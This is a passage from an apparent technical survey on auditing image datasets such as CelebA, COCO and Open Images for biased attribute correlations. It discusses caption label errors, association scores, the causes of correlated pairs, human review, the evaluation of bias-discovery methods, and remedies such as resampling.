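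Parent and colleagues offer a proof that errors in captions do not reverse the direction of a shift. Let α be the share of images with an entity whose captions mention it, and β the share of images without the entity whose captions mention it anyway. Then, on average:

observed Δ(e) = (α − β) × true Δ(e)

The factor α − β is the same as Se + Sp − 1 for human labels, and it is positive whenever the captions are better than chance. But the proof relies on α and β being the same among the top images as in the whole set, which may not be true if the query changes the proportion of women.

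Suppose women appear in 50% of all images and 80% of the top images, and the rest show men. A captioning model mentions arched eyebrows for 60% of the women who have them and 20% of the men who have them, and never mentions them for people who don't. In the whole set, 30% of each gender have arched eyebrows, so 12% of the captions mention them. Among the top images, only 25% of each gender have them, but 13% of the captions mention them. The captions therefore make arched eyebrows appear one point more common among the top images than in the whole set, when they are actually five points less common.

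The proof is also of little use for small shifts. For the top 100 of 2,000 images, it guarantees the right direction with 95% probability only if the expected shift in the captions is larger than about 15 points. Of the 15 shifts that Parent and colleagues compared between the two face datasets, only two are that large on FairFace. The other 13 may still be real, but the proof does not establish their direction.

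Hiding part of the image can prevent some of these errors. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) tests whether a vision-language model relies on backgrounds, using gender labels from a larger vision-language model. The researchers cut each person out and placed them on plain grey so that the background could not influence the labels. Makeup and hair could still influence a gender label because both remain visible. For makeup and eyebrows, the eyebrow strip suggested for human annotators would also work for a model, provided that it labelled makeup from an image with the eyebrows covered.

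### Longer lists of attributes

Machine labelling makes it easy to add attributes, but the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of attributes. GELDA's usual 50 attributes form 1,225 pairs. The longest list that Kabra and colleagues tried, with 20 categories of 20 attributes, would form 79,800 pairs, and about 3,990 of them would pass a 5% significance test by chance even if no attributes were correlated. The researchers kept their list short partly to avoid this problem and partly because longer lists contained more redundant attributes.

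Lists based on free text also contain near-duplicates. In the list of 40 caption pairs for CelebA, "beard" and "mustache" each appear in six pairs, with the same six partners and almost identical scores, so an auditor learns little more from all 12 pairs than from the six for either word.

Ranking the pairs on half of the images and checking them on the other half guards against chance findings, but not against labelling errors. If the same model labels both halves, an association caused by its errors will appear in both. The auditor should therefore recompute the top pairs' scores on a hand-labelled sample from the second half.

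## Deciding which ranked pairs are biases

Checks for third attributes, label errors and model reliance can shorten an audit's list of pairs, but someone still has to decide which remaining pairs are biases. Pairs rank highly for at least five reasons, only some of which are faults in the dataset.

### Five kinds of correlated pair

Some pairs are correlated by definition. A goatee is a kind of beard, so no face should have both the "Goatee" and the "No Beard" label. Terhörst and colleagues took the strong negative correlation between these two labels as a sign that CelebA's labels are sound. Biology explains most of the link between beards and men. The link between lipstick and women comes from convention, since nothing about a man's face prevents him from wearing lipstick.

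Other pairs come from how people collected the images. *CAT* (Li and Abd-Almageed, 2022) reports that 88% of the women in CelebA have the "Young" label, compared with 64% of the men. In the general population women are, if anything, slightly older than men on average, so the gap probably reflects which celebrities get photographed. The labels may understate the real age gap, because there are signs that annotators labelled men "Young" more readily than women.

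Labelling can also produce a correlated pair. "Pointy Nose" applies to 36% of the women and 16% of the men, and Ramaswamy and colleagues judged from examples that this label depends on perceived gender. COCO and Open Images provide clearer evidence. *REVISE* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) looked at people who were too small for anyone to tell their gender, or whose faces a detector could not find. Annotators had still described 77% of these people in COCO and 69% in Open Images as male. The setting seems to have influenced them, since male labels outnumbered female ones by 4.5 to 1 in outdoor transport scenes but only by 1.2 to 1 in shopping and dining scenes. Many of these people may have been men, but the annotators were guessing, and a model can learn their guesses.

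The following table gives the MCC and nPMI for examples of each kind, calculated from Li and Abd-Almageed's percentages and the base rates given earlier. The calculation assumes that no face has two contradictory labels.

| Main cause | Pair | MCC | nPMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Goatee, beard | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Definition | Gray hair, blond hair | −0.09 | −1 |
| Biology | Beard, male | 0.52 | 0.48 |
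| Biology | Bald, male | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Convention | Lipstick, female | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Convention | Necktie, male | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Collection | Young, female | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Labelling | Pointy nose, female | 0.22 | 0.17 |

No threshold on either score separates conventions from biological differences. Beards rank below lipstick but above neckties, although lipstick and neckties are both conventions. Extreme negative values don't separate them either. The nPMI is about −0.7 for heavy makeup and men and −0.67 or lower for beards and women, although the first reflects a convention and the second a biological difference.

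A better formula would not show which pairs are biases, because two pairs with the same four cell counts would have the same score even if biology caused one association and careless annotators caused the other.

Many pairs are also correlated for more than one reason. Biology limits who can grow a beard, but shaving is a convention, and annotators who counted stubble as a beard strengthened the association with men.

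### What to compare a pair with

Every association score measures how far a pair of attributes is from being independent. If having a beard were independent of gender, CelebA's training set would contain about 15,700 images of bearded women. It has fewer than 150. This is one of the largest gaps in the dataset, but nobody would expect to find that many bearded women in a random sample of the same size (162,770 faces).

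An auditor could instead compare the dataset with a real population. Wang and colleagues give the example of "mosque", a tag that is 30 times as common in photographs from Iran as in those from other countries. Iran may have more mosques, in which case the photographs represent it fairly. By this standard, the scarcity of bearded women in CelebA roughly matches the real population, but the link between youth and women is a distortion.

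Celebrity photographs probably exaggerate some conventions too. In CelebA, 80% of the women wear lipstick and 66% wear heavy makeup, which is presumably more than in everyday life. But most of these attributes, such as arched eyebrows, have no population statistics, so a proper comparison would require a second set of photographs labelled by the same rules.

For a model that people will use, the most relevant comparison is between its dataset and the population it will serve. Wang and colleagues found snow in 10% of a driving dataset's New York images but 0.3% of its Northern California images, and suggest tuning a model on weather similar to that of the place where it will run. Neither share is wrong in itself, but a driving model trained only on the Californian images would be poorly prepared for New York winters.

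In CelebA, about 61% of men and nearly all women have no beard, so the absence of a beard multiplies the odds that a face is male by about 0.61. At a military academy where every man must shave, it should leave the odds unchanged. A gender classifier that learned CelebA's proportions would underestimate the odds for every man there, and could misclassify those whose other features are ambiguous. In a community where 90% of men have beards, the correct factor would be 0.10, and the same classifier would overestimate the odds that a beardless face is male.

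Bearded women would fare much worse, because in CelebA's labels a beard is more than 250 times as common among men as among women. A classifier that uses this evidence fully would need overwhelming evidence from the rest of the face to classify a bearded woman as female. Ordinary testing would not reveal the problem. Li and Abd-Almageed's gender classifier was correct for 99.2% of the women in CelebA's test set. If bearded women are as rare in the test set as in the training set, a classifier could get every one of them wrong and lose at most 0.15 percentage points of accuracy.

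The decision changes again if the task is to detect beards, for example to check that workers in a food factory are wearing beard nets. Clean-shaven men are a minor concern here, because CelebA has about 41,300 pictures of them. But the model could miss a woman's beard because it has learned to look for a man.

Some people would compare a dataset with the world as it should be. Wang and colleagues describe a tension between this aim and representing the world as it is. They do not think equal numbers of women and men with every object are obviously the right target. An auditor who chooses an ideal standard like this should say so, because measuring a population cannot confirm it.

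### How audits settle the question

*REVISE* is a program that searches an image dataset for unusual patterns involving objects, people and places. Users can sort the results by statistical significance or by ratio. The program does not identify which patterns are harmful, but its creators give examples of how to respond to them. In COCO, people appear in 55% of the images with cake but only 15% of those with broccoli, so they suggest searching for more pictures of people with healthy food.

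Most of the suggestions are to collect more images of whatever is rare. This would be good advice to the company building a gender classifier if the rare images were of bearded women, but not if they were of faces labelled both "Goatee" and "No Beard", because any such images would be labelling mistakes. The suggestions are therefore useful only after the user has decided whether a pair is a bias. Wang and colleagues improved the program with the help of potential users, but did not test whether different users would make the same decisions.

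Common-Sense Bias Discovery, the caption-based method, has an optional human reviewer decide which correlated pairs are biases. Zhang, Fryer and colleagues call a correlation benign if it is natural and likely to hold elsewhere, such as "teeth" with "smile", and count "cat" with "couch" as spurious. But whether "teeth" with "smile" is benign depends on the task, since a smile detector that relies on visible teeth could miss closed-mouth smiles.

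Their results also show that how natural a pair seems is a poor guide to how harmful it is. They describe the link between receding hairlines and grey hair as matching common sense, but not robust. Their classifier recognised more than 99% of receding hairlines when the hair was grey, but was only 18.6% accurate on people with receding hairlines and dark hair. For cats and couches, a much odder pair, accuracy on the worst group was 84.9%, so a reviewer who dismissed unsurprising pairs would have missed the more harmful of the two.

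Another approach is to write down the expected relationships before seeing the ranking. Zhang, Wang and Zhu did this with their 597 judgments about which CelebA attributes should be related. Park and He took their expectation from media research, which holds that women's beauty is more closely tied to youth than men's, and tested whether CelebA's "Attractive" labels follow this pattern. In a model trained to predict "Attractive" from the other attributes, body-size labels lowered the predicted attractiveness of women but had little or a slightly positive effect for men. A prior expectation gives a verdict some support beyond the ranking, but this approach cannot assess a pair that nobody thought about in advance.

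Li and Abd-Almageed sorted attributes instead of pairs. They trained classifiers on equal numbers of women and men and measured average precision, which summarises how well a classifier ranks images with an attribute above those without it. They called nine attributes unbiased because average precision differed by no more than five percentage points between women and men. They described another 17 as masculine or feminine, and the remaining 13 as unrelated to sex but still a source of bias.

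These groups do not match the associations in the labels. "Oval Face" is in the feminine group, but its MCC with being female is only 0.12, lower than the 0.33 for "Wavy Hair", which is classed as unrelated to sex. "Young" is classed as unbiased despite the 24-point gap between women and men, because the classifier recognises it about equally well for both. Average precision also depends on how common an attribute is, as Park and He point out. For lipstick it was 99.0% among women and 22.1% among men, but a random ranking would score about 80% and 1%.

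The grouping has practical consequences. Li and Abd-Almageed balance the dataset by generating extra faces, and they make a face look female by giving it feminine attributes. Their list of these attributes includes "Attractive", so the new images can reinforce an association that Park and He treat as a bias.

### The case for and against human judgment

The best argument for human judgment is that the labels leave out most of what a person needs to decide whether a pair is a bias, including the task, the people affected and the history behind the association. Someone who looks at the pictures can also notice differences that don't show up in the counts. In Open Images, Wang and colleagues found no significant difference in how often women and men appear with an organ, but the men tended to be playing it, while the women were often just standing nearby. A ranking based on co-occurrence would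 place this pair near the bottom.

However, people judge the same attributes differently. Ramaswamy and colleagues thought the labels of six attributes depended on perceived gender. Li and Abd-Almageed's grouping, which was inspired by theirs, puts four of the six in its masculine and feminine groups, "Pointy Nose" among the attributes unrelated to sex, and "Young" among the unbiased ones. The two teams were asking somewhat different questions, but an auditor's list of suspected biases would depend on which grouping they used.

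People may disagree even about which attribute changes across a set of images, and deciding whether the change amounts to a bias is harder. Li and Xu asked ten people to name the attribute that changed most in sequences of generated faces. For one classifier, 68% of the answers were baldness or hair length. For another, the most common answer was age, but 36% of the answers were skin tone.

Reviewers may also miss a bias because it matches what they already expect. *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery* (2025) warns that reviewers' confirmation bias can lead them to accept wrong labels or reject acceptable ones. The guide is about scientific images and does not test reviewers of attribute pairs, but the risk seems at least as great for stereotypes. Someone who takes it for granted that women wear makeup and have arched eyebrows may see nothing to investigate in that pair.

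It would help if two people judged each pair without seeing each other's answers and recorded the task and population they had in mind. They should also see the classifier's accuracy for each of the four cells, which would have exposed the problem with receding hairlines at once.

### Measuring how well an audit finds biases

To measure an audit's accuracy, researchers need a list of the biases it should find. No such list exists for a natural dataset like CelebA, so they either plant biases themselves or use a substitute for the list.

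Li and Xu's search for changes that affect a classifier's predictions returns a direction in the space of numbers from which an image generator makes a picture. They tested it on two datasets with a few known attributes, SmallNORB (photographs of toys) and dSprites (simple shapes). They trained classifiers on samples in which 90% of the images followed a planted correlation, such as one between an object's shape and its size. In all, they tried 480 combinations of target attribute, planted bias and generator.

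They scored each result by the absolute cosine between the direction they found and the true one, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for perpendicular directions. The average score was 0.23 on SmallNORB and 0.17 on dSprites. These generators use ten numbers per image, and two random directions in ten dimensions score about 0.26 on average, so the method typically came no closer to the planted bias than a random guess would. Strengthening the planted correlation from 75% to 99% on SmallNORB raised the average score only from 0.23 to 0.25.

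Li and Xu's results look better on their main measure because it subtracts the similarity to the target attribute, which their method deliberately keeps low. On this measure, their method scored 0.12 and 0.05 on the two datasets, while a competing method scored −0.02 on both. These scores show that the method avoids mistaking the target for a bias, but they don't show that it finds the bias.

For real faces, they considered age, smiling, glasses and pose, and used whichever changed a gender classifier's predictions most as a stand-in for the true bias. The average score was 0.06 for a classifier trained on CelebA and 0.17 for one trained on FFHQ, another face dataset. Random directions would score about 0.035 here, because these generators use 512 numbers, so the method did better than chance. But the stand-in can only be one of four attributes, so if the classifier relied most on hair length,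 a method that correctly identified hair length would get a low score.

In *FACTS*, Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues look for groups of images that break a correlation, such as blond men. They first train a classifier, restricted so that it relies heavily on the easiest correlations. They then sort the images of each class into 36 clusters, using the classifier's outputs and a general description of each image's content. For each known group, they take the best-matching cluster and report the share of its top ten images that belong to the group. The table compares their results with those of Domino, an earlier method. NICO++ has photographs of six kinds of object in six settings, and the researchers chose how strongly object and setting were correlated.

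| Dataset | Images following the correlation | *FACTS* | Domino |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 95% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| CelebA, blond hair and gender | 98% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| NICO++ | 75% | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| NICO++ | 90% | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| NICO++ | 95% | 0.62 | 0.27 |

The improvement on NICO++ is large, but the scores make both methods look better than they are, because an auditor who did not already know the groups could not pick the best of the 216 clusters. Yenamandra and colleagues partly address this by sorting them by accuracy, which put most of the clusters that broke the correlation near the top. The clusters were also incomplete. With the strongest correlation, the best-matching cluster contained only 34% of a known group on average, compared with 15% for Domino.

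The CelebA result tests for only one known bias, so a method gets no credit for finding others. The definition of that bias is also loose. Yenamandra and colleagues call an attribute spurious if it is easier to learn than the class and most images with it, usually at least 70%, belong to one class. Men meet the second condition for "not blond", but so do women, 76% of whom are not blond.

Planted biases test only whether a pairwise audit can detect an association. A researcher who removes images until two unrelated attributes correlate has already decided that the correlation is a bias, so finding it doesn't show that anyone can tell a harmful association from a harmless one.

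### What to do after a verdict

The right response to a pair depends on its cause. Pairs that are true by definition need no correction, although the images that contradict them are worth checking for label errors. If labelling produced the pair, the remedy is to relabel the images or remove labels that nobody can judge. Wang and colleagues recommend removing gender labels when a person is too small to identify. If collection produced the pair, the best remedy is to add images of the missing combination. If the pair comes from biology or convention, the right response depends on what the model is for.

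Resampling is the response that takes the least work. It repeats or removes training images, or changes their weights, until one attribute is equally common with and without the other. It can work well if every cell of the table has enough correctly labelled images. In Zhang, Fryer and colleagues' experiment on cats and couches, reweighting raised worst-group accuracy from 84.9% to 90.6%. The exact weights mattered little, since halving the extra weight still gave 88.1% and doubling it gave 90.4%.

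A classifier can be biased even when its training set has equal numbers of women and men. Li and Abd-Almageed trained one on such a set, and for nine attributes it had an average gap of 23.4 percentage points between women and men in how often it recognised an attribute that was present. Resampling the images reduced this gap to 9.4 points but lowered average precision from 74.7% to 68.8%. Average precision fell most for double chins, a label that only 1% of women and 10% of men have. It dropped from 61.2% to 46.4%, while the gap for that label shrank from 26.7 points to 4.2. Adding generated faces instead of resampling reduced the average gap to 8.4 points, with average precision at 72.6%.

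Beards and gender are close to a worst case for resampling. To make the two independent without changing how common either is, each image of a bearded woman would have to count at least 110 times. At CelebA's average of 20 photographs per person, these images could show as few as seven women. Some of those women probably have no beard, given how many beard labels are wrong, and resampling would multiply those errors too. The alternative, discarding images until all four combinations of beard and gender are equally common, would leave fewer than 600 of the 162,770 images.

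Resampling also cannot balance an attribute that nobody has labelled, which may be why weakening the correlation between blond hair and gender did not change which parts of the image models relied on. And it can create new correlations, because repeating an image repeats all of its attributes. If most of the few bearded women in the dataset were wearing hats, giving them more weight would also strengthen the correlation between beards and hats. An auditor should therefore recompute the whole ranking with the new weights before training a model on them.
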